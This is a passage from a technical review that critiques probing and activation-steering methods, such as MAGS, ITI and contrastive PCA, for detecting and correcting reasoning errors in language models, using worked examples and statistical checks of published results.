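Here $M$ is the frozen model, $a_i$ is a correct answer to problem $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log-probability of its tokens. If the model had solved the problem, $a_i$ was its own expression; otherwise it was a reference solution. The method chooses a vector for its effect on the answer rather than for how well it detects errors. It requires repeated passes through the model, which was practical because the model had only 3 million parameters. It also needs a later attention layer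 to carry the change to the answer tokens, which ruled out 11 of 41 candidate locations. In the residual stream and feed-forward blocks, the optimised vectors were barely closer to the plane spanned by the probe and mean-difference vectors than random vectors would be. They were closer to it in a few attention heads.

### More dimensions than examples

Activations often have more coordinates than a researcher has graded examples, in which case success on the training data is uninformative. A direction $w$ and offset $b$ separate $n$ examples if $w\cdot h_i + b$ equals the label $t_i$ for every example. This gives $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns. If $n \le d+1$ and the points have no special alignment, a solution exists for every possible labelling, including a random one. For example, a straight line can separate three points in a plane under any labelling, unless the points lie on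 one line. Four points cannot always be separated, for instance when the labels of a square's corners alternate.

The danger persists when $n$ exceeds $d+1$. For points in general position, half of all labellings are separable when $n = 2(d+1)$, and nearly all are when $n$ is well below that.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses 444 programming tasks, each with an activation of 2,560 numbers. A probe could fit any labelling of those tasks perfectly. The dataset would need about 5,122 tasks before a random labelling had an even chance of being impossible to fit perfectly. Even if the probe's scores had to equal the labels exactly, the solutions would form a 2,117-dimensional space, so the training data alone do not determine a direction.

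Testing on held-out problems exposes a memorised fit, because weights that encode coin flips score about 0.5 on new problems. The coding study used one attempt per task, so no task could appear in both the training and test sets. Prompt length alone predicted success above chance, so the study included a version of the probe that removed the linear effect of prompt length from every coordinate, estimating that effect only from the training tasks. The study read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Every attempt at a task shares that activation, so even a clean held-out score can indicate only how likely the model is to fail, not which attempt contains the error.

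Regularisation helps to choose among the many directions that fit. Without a penalty, logistic regression on separable data has no finite solution, since scaling up a separating $w$ always lowers the loss. The penalty favours small weights, which makes the probe less likely to depend on accidental differences in coordinates that hardly vary. LDA needs regularisation when examples are scarce because it inverts a covariance matrix. For 2,560 coordinates that matrix has about 3.3 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 444 examples has no inverse until the researcher adds a term such as $\lambda I$. The difference of means requires only 2,560 estimates, which is one reason to prefer it on small datasets despite its weaker reading. Researchers have to choose $\lambda$ on data separate from the test problems, or they will fit it to the test set.

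Small test sets can also inflate scores. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) trained probes on 200 traces, each represented by 3,584 numbers, to predict at token 150 whether the model would ever finish reasoning. The best of 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across five held-out folds. However, they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value. If they did this in each fold, with about 15 unfinished and 25 finished traces, a useless probe would average about 0.58. Picking the best layer would raise that further, so these figures are weak evidence of an early signal.

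### Arithmetic errors without a single direction

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied addition, where the exact error is known. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, sums such as 327 + 471 and read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. The model got about 1% of nearly 320,000 sums wrong, and almost all of those mistakes affected the hundreds digit. They selected 800 sums, half of which the model had answered wrongly, and trained probes on 70% of them to predict the hundreds digit.

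In the later layers, probes were around 92% accurate at recovering the digit the model was about to write. Other probes recovered the correct digit with accuracy above 90%, even though the model wrote a different digit in half the cases. A linear formula that output the digit as a number performed poorly. The successful probes included a circular probe, which projects the activation onto a plane and converts the angle there into a digit, and logistic regression with a separate weight vector for each digit.

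Most of the error detectors combined two such readings, one of the model's digit and one of the correct digit, and reported an error when they differed. Another was a small neural network trained directly to classify answers as right or wrong. All the detectors were near chance accuracy (50%) in early layers, and most exceeded 90% in late ones.

None of these detectors is a single linear error direction, and comparing two digits shows why one might not exist. Suppose there are only two possible digits, coded as −1 and 1, and the activation has two coordinates, the model's digit and the correct digit. Errors are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and correct answers are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four are equally common, both groups have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. Every linear probe then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, although comparing the two coordinates identifies every error.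 Real activations may not be this symmetrical, and Sun and colleagues did not test a plain linear probe for correctness. Their result shows that a model can encode precise information about an error, but not that this information lies along one direction.

Sun and colleagues then tested the same detectors on written reasoning. They took word problems from GSM8K that need only addition, replaced the numbers with new three-digit ones, and had the model write each step as an equation. On 685 such steps, the accuracy of detectors trained on this kind of reasoning stayed at or near chance until about layer 15 of 26, then rose to between 80% and 90%. Detectors trained only on bare sums transferred well, reaching up to 85% without further training.

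The transfer result is the stronger of the two because a detector trained on isolated sums could not have learned to use a step's position in the trace. A detector trained on steps from the traces could have, because Sun and colleagues took the first equation from each trace with no mistakes and the first wrong equation, which could come later, from every other trace. When the model reasoned in ordinary sentences instead of fixed equations, the best detector trained on isolated sums fell to 72%.

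Balanced test sets also make a detector look more reliable than it would be in everyday use. If it caught 95% of errors and raised a false alarm on 5% of correct sums, only about one in six alarms would be correct at the model's natural error rate. Sun and colleagues used the detector to choose which GSM8K steps the model should redo. In this roughly balanced set, it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Asking the model to redo them fixed at most 21 of the wrong steps, and most versions of the request left all the correct ones intact.

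### Intermediate answers in long reasoning

Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split traces at such words to get several labels from each trace. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer in each piece and checked it against the reference. A probe then used the last-layer activations at the piece's last token to predict whether that answer was right.

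Zhang and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), AIME and a set of logic questions called KnowLogic. Their probes were either linear or had a hidden layer of 16 or 32 units. For each combination of model and dataset, they kept the smallest probe from the ten settings with the best validation accuracy. It was linear for 15 of the 24 combinations. For the other nine, all ten of the best settings were nonlinear, so a hidden layer gave at least a slight advantage on the validation data.

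For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning generated by the larger DeepSeek-R1, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The AUROC for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test contained only 104 answers from 25 problems. The predicted probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies, with an average gap of at most 0.1 in 21 of the 24 cases.

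Plain accuracy is less informative. The probe for the Llama model classified 80% of the MATH answers correctly, but always predicting "right" might have done almost as well, since 77% of the answers in its training data were right. The training sets were also small relative to the size of the activations. With about 5,000 MATH answers for training and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a linear probe could have fitted nearly any labelling, so only the results on the separate test problems count as evidence.

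The Llama probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83, but the GSM8K probe scored only 0.56 on KnowLogic. Transfer was not always reliable within mathematics either. For QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, the MATH probe scored 0.55 on GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to stop the Llama model's reasoning on MATH. Stopping at the first intermediate answer with a predicted probability above 0.85 kept accuracy at about 88% and reduced the number of generated tokens by 24%. A threshold of 0.9 reduced tokens by 19%, with the same accuracy as full reasoning. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave up to 5 points lower accuracy for the same reduction in tokens. The probe therefore provides useful information about individual answers, whatever its weight vector represents.

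#### Later criticisms

Nwadike and colleagues object that the study leaves out traces that never finish. When they ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME problems, 56.7% of its traces exceeded 10,000 tokens, the limit in the stopping experiment. Unfinished traces can account for most failures. In the first run by Oladri and colleagues, which used the same model and limit on 200 older AIME problems, 96.5% of the finished traces were correct, compared with 11.5% of the unfinished ones. Of the 81 wrong traces, 77 were unfinished. Dropping the unfinished traces would remove nearly all the errors, but keeping them would let a probe score well by detecting cut-off traces, as in Kirin's GSM8K data.

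The objection is weaker against the main results. Zhang and colleagues allowed 30,000 tokens per trace when collecting data for the probes, and discarded only traces that exceeded this limit. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this left 29 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The losses were larger on KnowLogic, where only 762 of up to 1,000 training problems remained for the smallest model. The stopping experiment used a different model and problems from MATH, which are easier than AIME problems.

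Nwadike and colleagues also warn that MATH was public before these models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on truncated questions from MATH-500, a test set drawn from MATH. Given the first 60% of a question, the model reproduced the rest exactly in more than half of cases. Given the first 40%, it did so in 39.2%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is derived from that model. A familiar problem could affect the activations in a way that predicts a correct answer without any check of the reasoning.

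Memorisation is unlikely to explain R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME score. Zhang and colleagues trained on problems up to 2024 and tested on those from 2025, and Oladri and colleagues place the model's training cutoff in July 2024, before the test problems existed. However, 30 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

The probe may also mainly recognise hard problems, as the probe of Yuan and colleagues may have done, and neither objection covers this. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reconstructed another published probe, applied to the early part of a trace, using 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. It then evaluated the probe separately within each of the 22 problems that accounted for 94% of the failures. It concluded that linear probes on last-token activations detect information about the problem, which fades as the model writes, rather than whether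 the attempt will succeed. Activations at an intermediate answer could contain more information, since the model has committed to a result by then. Traces with both right and wrong intermediate answers would allow a direct test, but Zhang and colleagues pooled answers from all problems when computing their scores.

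## Estimating an error subspace from per-problem differences

Averaging the difference vectors can hide errors that shift activations in different directions. If half the mistakes shift a head's output by (0, 1) and the other half by (0, −1), the average shift is zero. Li and colleagues therefore keep a separate difference vector for each problem and look for a few directions that account for most of the differences. MAGS uses these directions to detect and correct errors during generation.

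Li and colleagues give several reasons to expect such directions. A model that fails a problem often solves it on another attempt, so it has the knowledge it needs. Human annotators place most mistakes at intermediate steps. Earlier research also found attention heads with specialised jobs, such as copying or retrieving information, so a reasoning failure could plausibly involve particular heads. These findings justify looking inside the trace and at individual heads, but they have little bearing on how many dimensions the errors occupy.

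### From difference vectors to a basis

For each head, Li and colleagues stack the difference vectors of $N$ problems as the rows of a matrix $D$ and compute its singular value decomposition:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix}\delta_1^\top\\ \vdots\\ \delta_N^\top\end{pmatrix} = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$, the right singular vectors, are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the space of head outputs. The first is the unit vector $u$ that maximizes $\sum_i (\delta_i\cdot u)^2$. The second maximizes the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. The squares of the singular values in $\Sigma$ are the values of this sum for the corresponding vectors. The first $k$ right singular vectors become the rows of a matrix $B$, and their span is the head's error subspace.

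Suppose three problems have the difference vectors (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). For a direction $u = (u_1, u_2, u_3)$ the sum is

$$(2u_1+u_2)^2 + (2u_1-u_2)^2 + (2u_1)^2 = 12u_1^2 + 2u_2^2$$

The first direction is therefore (1, 0, 0), the shift that all three errors share. It accounts for 12/14, or 86%, of the total squared length.

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) gives a different answer because it first subtracts the mean row, (2, 0, 0). The rows become (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the first direction becomes (0, 1, 0). With $k = 1$, the estimated subspace then contains only the direction along which the problems differ, and excludes the shift they share, which is perpendicular to it.

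The general relation, with $\bar\delta$ for the mean difference vector, is

$$\sum_i \delta_i\delta_i^\top = \sum_i (\delta_i-\bar\delta)(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^\top + N\,\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top$$

The uncentred method uses the left side, and PCA uses only the first term on the right. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) uses the same relation and reports that, in its data, the first uncentred direction was almost parallel to the mean. This does not always happen. If the second coordinates in the example were 5 and −5 instead of 1 and −1, the sum would be $12u_1^2 + 50u_2^2$, and the first direction would be (0, 1, 0) even without centring.

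Li and colleagues call the procedure in MAGS PCA and describe the subspace as the directions of greatest variance across problems. That description fits PCA with the mean subtracted, but their equations do not subtract it. Standard PCA software subtracts the mean automatically, so someone who followed the description could get a different subspace from someone who followed the equations. *Covariance matrix preparation for quantum principal component analysis* (2022) calls even the name "PCA without centering" questionable, because the method uses the matrix of second moments instead of the covariance matrix.

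Both versions are in use. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers one option that applies PCA directly to the differences and another that first subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. The midpoint option turns each difference $\delta$ into two vectors, $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$. These average to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing, and the option returns (1, 0, 0) in the example. The direct option returns (0, 1, 0) if its PCA routine subtracts the mean.

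Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that choosing the mean difference or the first principal component of the differences can affect steering results. They steered a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters towards seven behaviours and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, accuracy was 90% with the mean difference and 68% with the principal component. For self-awareness, the figures were 80% and 32%. In the corrigibility data, the two kinds of answer differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component, as they do in the example after centring.

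Im and Li also point out that if every pair differs by the same vector, the differences have no variance, so PCA has no first direction to find. This objection does not apply to the equations in MAGS, because they use an uncentred decomposition, which still recovers the shared vector.

### A basis that does not depend on which trace was wrong

Reversing the sign of a difference vector does not change $\delta_i\delta_i^\top$, so the uncentred basis stays the same. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) proves this for ProFS, an earlier method that decomposes differences between toxic and non-toxic texts and removes the resulting directions from a model's weights. In GPT-2, ProFS reduced toxicity almost as well when half of the labels were wrong.

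Robustness to bad labels is an advantage when the pairs are known to differ mainly in toxicity, but it is less useful when searching for error. If each problem contributes one correct and one incorrect trace, as Li and colleagues describe for their steering experiments, swapping the two labels does not change $B$. The basis then describes how two attempts at the same problem tend to differ, and two correct attempts would differ too. Correctness still affects MAGS through the selection of mixed-outcome problems, the reference point for the score, the threshold and the choice of heads.

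When each problem has one correct and one incorrect trace, shuffling the labels within each problem leaves the basis unchanged, so it cannot serve as a control. A better control would build a basis from pairs of correct traces of the same problem and compare it with $B$.

Centred PCA does depend on the signs. If the second vector in the example is reversed to (−2, 1, 0), the first centred direction becomes about (0.99, −0.13, 0), only 7 degrees from the shared shift. This is why Zou and colleagues' method can find a shared shift even with centring. They often pair texts at random, without labels, so the differences point both ways and average to roughly zero, and the shared shift shows up as variance. They then use labels to choose the direction's sign.

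The researcher must also choose $k$. For ProFS, a statistical estimate of rank most often gave two or three directions per layer, and cross-validation led to two for GPT-2 and ten for four larger models. In GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded mostly to swear words and insults, while the third and fourth corresponded to general topics such as politics, so a larger $k$ would have included directions with little connection to toxicity. Li and colleagues plot activations along the first four directions but report neither the singular values nor the $k$ used in their experiments.

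Per-problem differences can also be clustered rather than reduced to a small basis. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) compares the model's residual stream during a wrong attempt with its residual stream as it reads the reference solution, and clusters the differences. It keeps 142 cluster centres as steering vectors and applies the one that best matches the current state. Clustering preserves the sign of each difference and doesn't assume that a few directions are enough. But having 142 centres isn't evidence of high dimension, because any number of vectors can lie in one plane. The differences reflect style as well as error, because the model did not write the reference solution.

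### Scoring a token

MAGS compares each new head output with a single reference point $\mu_c$, the average output of that head over all tokens in all correct training traces. The score is the squared length of the deviation within the error subspace:

$$d_t = \lVert B(a_t - \mu_c)\rVert^2$$

In the example, let $k = 1$, $B = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\mu_c = (0, 0, 0)$. The activations (3, 1, 5) and (−3, 1, 5) both have a score of $(\pm 3)^2 = 9$, even though (−3, 1, 5) lies on the side away from error if errors increase the first coordinate.

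Squaring can waste much of the signal. Suppose that positions along $u$ follow normal distributions with equal variance in both groups, and that the correct group is centred on $\mu_c$. If the signed position $u\cdot a$ has an AUROC of $p$, the squared score has an AUROC of

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is because $|x| > |y|$ only when $x-y$ and $x+y$ have the same sign. Under these assumptions, the two are independent and each is positive with probability $p$, so a signed AUROC of 0.76 falls to about 0.64, and one of 0.60 falls to 0.52.

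The squared score can also detect errors that have no shared direction. If both groups are centred on $\mu_c$ but the incorrect one has twice the standard deviation, the AUROC is $(2/\pi)\arctan 2 \approx 0.70$. Incorrect traces then tend to lie further from the centre on both sides, and their average shift is zero. The wider spread could be a real and useful sign of error, but subtracting a fixed error vector could not correct it. The squared score's AUROC alone can't distinguish a wider spread from a shift in a shared direction.

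Li and colleagues fit the basis to per-problem differences because the main directions in raw activations would reflect topic and difficulty. But they cannot subtract a new problem's average activation for correct reasoning, because it is unknown during generation. They compare the activation with the global centre instead, which brings back the problem's effect on the activation.

Suppose correct traces of problem A are at 4 along $u$ and incorrect ones at 6, while those of problem B are at −4 and −2. An error adds 2 in both problems, so the decomposition finds the right direction. The correct traces average 0, which gives these scores:

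| Trace | Position along $u$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 4 | 16 |
| A, incorrect | 6 | 36 |
| B, correct | −4 | 16 |
| B, incorrect | −2 | 4 |

The AUROC is 0.5 even though the direction is perfect, because the error in problem B moves the activation towards the centre. Using the signed position would give an AUROC of 0.75. Real problems may differ less along $u$ than these two, but how much they differ has to be measured, because subtraction during fitting doesn't show it.

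### Correcting the head output

MAGS intervenes when a score exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues set this threshold for each head at a chosen percentile of the token scores in correct training traces. Some tokens in correct traces therefore exceed it, although Li and colleagues describe the threshold as leaving correct steps undisturbed. At the 95th percentile, for example, a typical correct trace of 300 tokens would trigger about 15 corrections in each monitored head.

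The correction removes part or all of the deviation within the error subspace:

$$\tilde a_t = a_t - \alpha\,B^\top B\,(a_t-\mu_c), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

If the threshold in the first example is 4, the activation (3, 1, 5) triggers a correction. With $\alpha = 1$ it becomes (0, 1, 5), and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it becomes (1.5, 1, 5). The activation (1, 1, 5) has a score of 1 and stays as it is. Steering with a fixed vector, such as (−2, 0, 0), would shift every activation by the same amount, including those already at the centre.

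The model applies the correction to the head's output before mixing it into the residual stream. This adds little computation. With three heads of 128 numbers each and $k = 4$, computing the scores takes about 1,500 multiplications per token, compared with billions for the whole model.

Li and colleagues prove that the correction leaves every direction outside the error subspace unchanged. Because the correction uses an orthogonal projection, this would be true even for a randomly chosen subspace. The correction can still remove useful information inside the subspace. In the table, for example, full correction moves the incorrect trace of problem A from 6 to 0, although a correct trace would be at 4.

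The paper sometimes calls its target a "low-dimensional correctness manifold", which is misleading. After full correction, an activation can have any value in the directions outside the error subspace. With $k = 4$ and 128 numbers per head, the set of possible corrected states has 124 dimensions. Only the error subspace is low-dimensional, because the researchers chose a small value for its dimension, $k$.

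### The detection test

Li and colleagues tested the score on traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for Math-Instruct problems. They recorded the heads in layers 8, 16, 24 and 31, fitted the subspaces on 70% of the problems and tested on the other 30%. At each head, they scored each trace by its highest token score, then computed the head's AUROC for telling incorrect traces from correct ones. Their plot marks the heads with an AUROC above 0.65. They describe the signal as sparse and conclude that the drift is "structured" and confined to particular heads.

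Splitting by problem is a real strength, but the test screened 128 heads, and some may have crossed 0.65 by luck. How many depends on the size of the test set, which the paper does not give. If useless heads have roughly normal AUROCs around 0.5, the expected numbers are:

| Test traces of each kind | Standard deviation of a useless head's AUROC | Useless heads expected above 0.65, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
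| 20 | 0.092 | about 7 |
| 50 | 0.058 | about 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.041 | about 0.02 |

With a hundred or more independent traces of each kind, even one marked head would be unlikely to arise by chance. Several traces of the same problem provide less evidence than the same number of traces from different problems, so the table's figures are somewhat optimistic.

Trace length could also contribute, because a longer trace has more chances of an extreme score. If every token score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the highest score in a 500-token incorrect trace would exceed that in a 300-token correct trace with probability 500/800, or 0.625. If the incorrect trace had 600 tokens, the probability would be 0.667, above the threshold for marking a head, even with no difference in the activations. Neighbouring tokens have related scores, which would change the size of this effect.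 Li and colleagues do not compare their detector with trace length alone.

Sampling noise could also make an evenly spread signal look localised. Suppose all 128 heads had a true AUROC of 0.62, and sampling noise had a standard deviation of 0.03. About 20 heads would exceed 0.65, so the marks would look sparse. To rule this out, the marked heads would have to stand out again on fresh problems, or the AUROCs would have to vary by more than sampling noise can explain. The experiment also did not test the other 28 layers, so it cannot locate the signal within the whole network.

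If "structured" means low-dimensional, the test does not establish that either. Establishing it would require comparing the singular values with those that noise alone produces.

### Steering results

To choose which heads to steer, Li and colleagues ranked them by AUROC on held-out problems, using each head's average token score rather than its highest. They corrected only the top one or three heads. They fitted the subspaces on separate training data and tested on two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4b-it, a small open model from Google.

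One baseline was Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), the method that Li, Patel and colleagues developed for truthfulness, which shifts selected heads along fixed directions. The table gives the fraction of problems solved, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Benchmark and number of problems | Model | Unsteered | ITI | MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | Llama | 0.478 (0.428–0.516) | 0.498 (0.456–0.540) | 0.530 (0.486–0.574) |
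| MATH-500 (500) | Gemma | 0.614 (0.572–0.656) | 0.646 (0.604–0.688) | 0.648 (0.606–0.690) |
| GSM8K (1,319) | Llama | 0.860 (0.841–0.879) | 0.855 (0.836–0.874) | 0.867 (0.848–0.886) |
| GSM8K (1,319) | Gemma | 0.899 (0.887–0.911) | 0.913 (0.897–0.927) | 0.913 (0.898–0.928) |
| HumanEval (164) | Llama | 0.561 (0.494–0.640) | 0.573 (0.494–0.646) | 0.604 (0.524–0.677) |
| HumanEval (164) | Gemma | 0.560 (0.482–0.634) | 0.463 (0.384–0.537) | 0.604 (0.524–0.677) |
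| MBPP (427) | Llama | 0.562 (0.515–0.609) | 0.548 (0.501–0.595) | 0.574 (0.527–0.621) |
| MBPP (427) | Gemma | 0.587 (0.543–0.635) | 0.557 (0.511–0.604) | 0.604 (0.557–0.649) |

MAGS beat the unsteered model in all eight comparisons, but the intervals overlap in every one. On MATH-500, Gemma solved only one more problem with MAGS than with ITI.

A gain can be statistically significant even when the intervals overlap, particularly when both versions attempt the same problems. On MATH-500, the Llama model solved 265 problems with MAGS and 239 without. This net gain of 26 would be significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 176 problems changed outcome in total, for example if 60 answers changed from wrong to right and 34 from right to wrong. Li and colleagues report only a separate interval for each version, so readers cannot carry out this test.

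The figure of 0.530 is also the best of six settings that Li and colleagues tried on MATH-500:

| Heads corrected | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.7$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| Top 1 | not reported | not reported | 0.492 | 0.530 |

The six settings average 0.507, a gain of about 3 points rather than 5. Picking the best result favours every steering method over the unsteered model, which has no settings to tune. It doesn't obviously favour MAGS over the other steering methods, since the main results for ITI and Angular Steering (which rotates activations by a fixed angle) are also the best of nine and twelve settings, respectively.

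The MAGS results varied less across settings than those of ITI, which ranged from 0.214 to 0.498. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but they applied MAGS to at most three heads and ITI to between 24 and 96, and MAGS can never move an activation beyond the centre. Smaller interventions would probably do less damage at bad settings. The settings also varied only the number of heads and the strength, not $k$, which matters most for a claim about low dimension.

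Code generation provides the best evidence for intervening only when needed. On HumanEval, MAGS raised Gemma's score by 4.4 points, while ITI reduced it by almost 10. Angular Steering also reduced it, as did contrastive decoding, which compares the predictions of a larger and a smaller model. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to MAGS's threshold, which prevents intervention when the code is already going well. This is plausible, but they did not test MAGS without the threshold, and MAGS also intervenes on fewer heads, which could explain part of the difference.

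They also used MAGS to generate molecules with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. MAGS raised the share of valid molecules from 50.4% to 54.8%, while ITI raised it to 57.8%. The average score for predicted binding to a target protein, where lower is better, improved from −7.36 to −7.54 with MAGS and worsened to −7.20 with ITI. A version of MAGS with separate subspaces and heads for validity and binding kept validity at 54.8% and improved the binding score to −7.56. These results suggest that the procedure is useful beyond mathematics and code, though an invalid molecule is a rather different failure from a reasoning error.

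### What a random subspace would have shown

Li and colleagues support their geometric account with a plot of activations along the first four error directions. Unsteered traces drift away from the region that correct traces occupy, while traces under MAGS return to it after a correction and stay there. The return is expected, because the correction moves activations towards the correct average along the plotted directions. The fact that they stay there is more informative, but later corrections could also explain it.

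Li and colleagues do not report a more revealing control, which would use a random subspace of equal rank in the same heads, with its own threshold. A random subspace also gives a score for distance from the centre, and correcting along it also moves unusual activations back towards it. If the random subspace detected errors and raised accuracy as much as the fitted one, the particular directions would not matter.

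Raising $k$ to the full 128 dimensions would provide another comparison, because a full correction would then replace the head's entire output with its average over correct traces. If accuracy improved just as much, the benefit would come from briefly suppressing an unreliable head, and a low-dimensional subspace would not help explain it.

*CASS-RTL* (Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related method to steer models that write code for digital circuits. To choose heads, it measures how much a head's attention changes between a correct and an incorrect design, and subtracts how much it changes between two correct designs written differently. This helps exclude heads that respond only to style. It joins the outputs of 30 such heads into one vector $X$, which lets it model the heads together. MAGS treats each head separately, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

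Akyash and colleagues then subtract the correct mean from correct samples and the incorrect mean from incorrect ones before applying PCA. This removes the average difference between the groups, so the basis consists of directions in which samples of the same kind vary most. LDA would shrink the weight on these directions. The correction nevertheless has the same algebra as in MAGS:

$$X \leftarrow X - \alpha\,BB^\top(X-\mu^+)$$

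Here $\mu^+$ is the correct mean and the columns of $B$ are the directions. The method applies the correction at every token, without a threshold, at a strength of 0.3. On VerilogEval, a set of circuit-design tasks, it raised the first-attempt success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.1% to 48.7%, compared with 44.8% for a reimplementation of ITI.

A basis fitted without the average error shift can therefore still improve accuracy, so the gains of MAGS are weaker evidence of what its directions represent. But the two methods differ in their tasks, models and number of heads. The directions fitted in CASS-RTL also seem to overlap with the shift anyway, since the first two components visibly separate correct from incorrect samples.

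Akyash and colleagues also tested their choice of heads by disabling them. Accuracy fell sharply, but it fell only slightly when they disabled the same number of random heads. This is evidence that the selected heads matter for writing correct circuits, though a head can be necessary for good code without representing error. Their control used random heads, so neither method has been compared with random directions inside the same heads.

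The limitations that Li and colleagues acknowledge are mostly practical. MAGS needs correct and incorrect traces of the same problems, which may be hard to collect in some fields, and it monitors a fixed set of heads even if different steps need different ones. They also leave open whether a subspace fitted on one kind of task, such as arithmetic, would work on another, such as symbolic reasoning.

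## Projections that suppress ordinary variation

MAGS cancels the effect of the problem by comparing correct and incorrect traces of the same problem. Researchers often have only one trace per problem, as in ProcessBench, so they can't make this comparison. The activations also reflect the topic, the sentence structure and the position in the text, and these usually matter much more than any effect of error. Ordinary PCA on the activations of wrong steps would therefore mostly find directions that separate geometry from algebra, or early steps from late ones.

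Contrastive PCA suppresses ordinary variation by subtracting the variation found in correct steps. HARP keeps only directions that barely affect the model's next token, and TILR takes its directions from the differences between two versions of a model.

### Contrastive PCA

In *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the idea with handwritten zeros and ones pasted onto photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA found directions that described the grass. When they added a second set of grass photographs without digits and penalised directions along which those photographs varied, two clusters appeared, one for each digit.

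The method finds the unit vector

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1} v^\top (C_X - \alpha C_Y)\,v$$

where $C_X$ is the covariance matrix of the data of interest, $C_Y$ is that of the background data, and $\alpha \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the top eigenvector of $C_X - \alpha C_Y$, and further eigenvectors give further directions. With $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary PCA. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only directions along which the background does not vary at all remain eligible.

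Suppose the activations of reasoning steps have a topic axis and an error axis. Correct steps have variances of 8 and 1 along them, and wrong steps have variances of 10 and 2. The choice of axis then depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Topic axis, $10 - 8\alpha$ | Error axis, $2 - \alpha$ | Chosen axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | topic |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | topic |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | error |
| 2 | −6 | 0 | error |

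The switch happens at $\alpha = 8/7$, but if $\alpha$ is too large, the method can choose an axis that is unrelated to error and hardly varies. For example, if a third axis has a variance of 0.01 in both groups, its value at $\alpha = 3$ is −0.02. This is higher than the error axis's value of −1, so the method chooses the third axis.

Limited data make $\alpha$ harder to choose. A variance estimated from $n$ independent samples has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the true variance. With 200 steps this is 10%, or 0.8 for a variance of 8, which is nearly as large as the real difference of 1 on the error axis. *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows that this noise biases contrastive PCA towards high-variance directions. In one of its simulations, $\alpha = 2.6$ gave the right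 answer but 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

They also compared photographs of happy and angry faces with neutral photographs of the same people. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the faces formed clean clusters by skin colour rather than expression. With $\alpha = 1.7$, they separated by expression, but less cleanly, so an analyst without labels could easily have preferred the clusters based on skin colour. De Oliveira and colleagues propose dividing the difference in variance by the total variance instead. In the example above, this gives 2/18 = 0.11 for the topic axis and 1/3 = 0.33 for the error axis, so the error axis ranks higher and no $\alpha$ is needed.

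Subtraction also assumes that the variation errors add is uncorrelated with ordinary variation. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) notes that the difference between the covariance matrices equals the covariance of the signal only if signal and background are uncorrelated. If error adds a component with variance 1 whose covariance with the ordinary variation on the same axis is −0.5, the total variance does not change and the method misses the error.

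### GeoReason

Alvarez and Baheri apply contrastive PCA to reasoning steps in a method called GeoReason. They take each step's average activation $h_t$ in the final layer and express it relative to the correct steps of its own trace:

$$\tilde h_t = \frac{h_t - \bar h_0}{\sigma_0 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar h_0$ is the mean of the trace's correct steps, $\sigma_0$ is their typical deviation from that mean per coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. This removes anything that stays the same throughout a trace, such as its topic. From the normalised steps of all training traces they form the matrix

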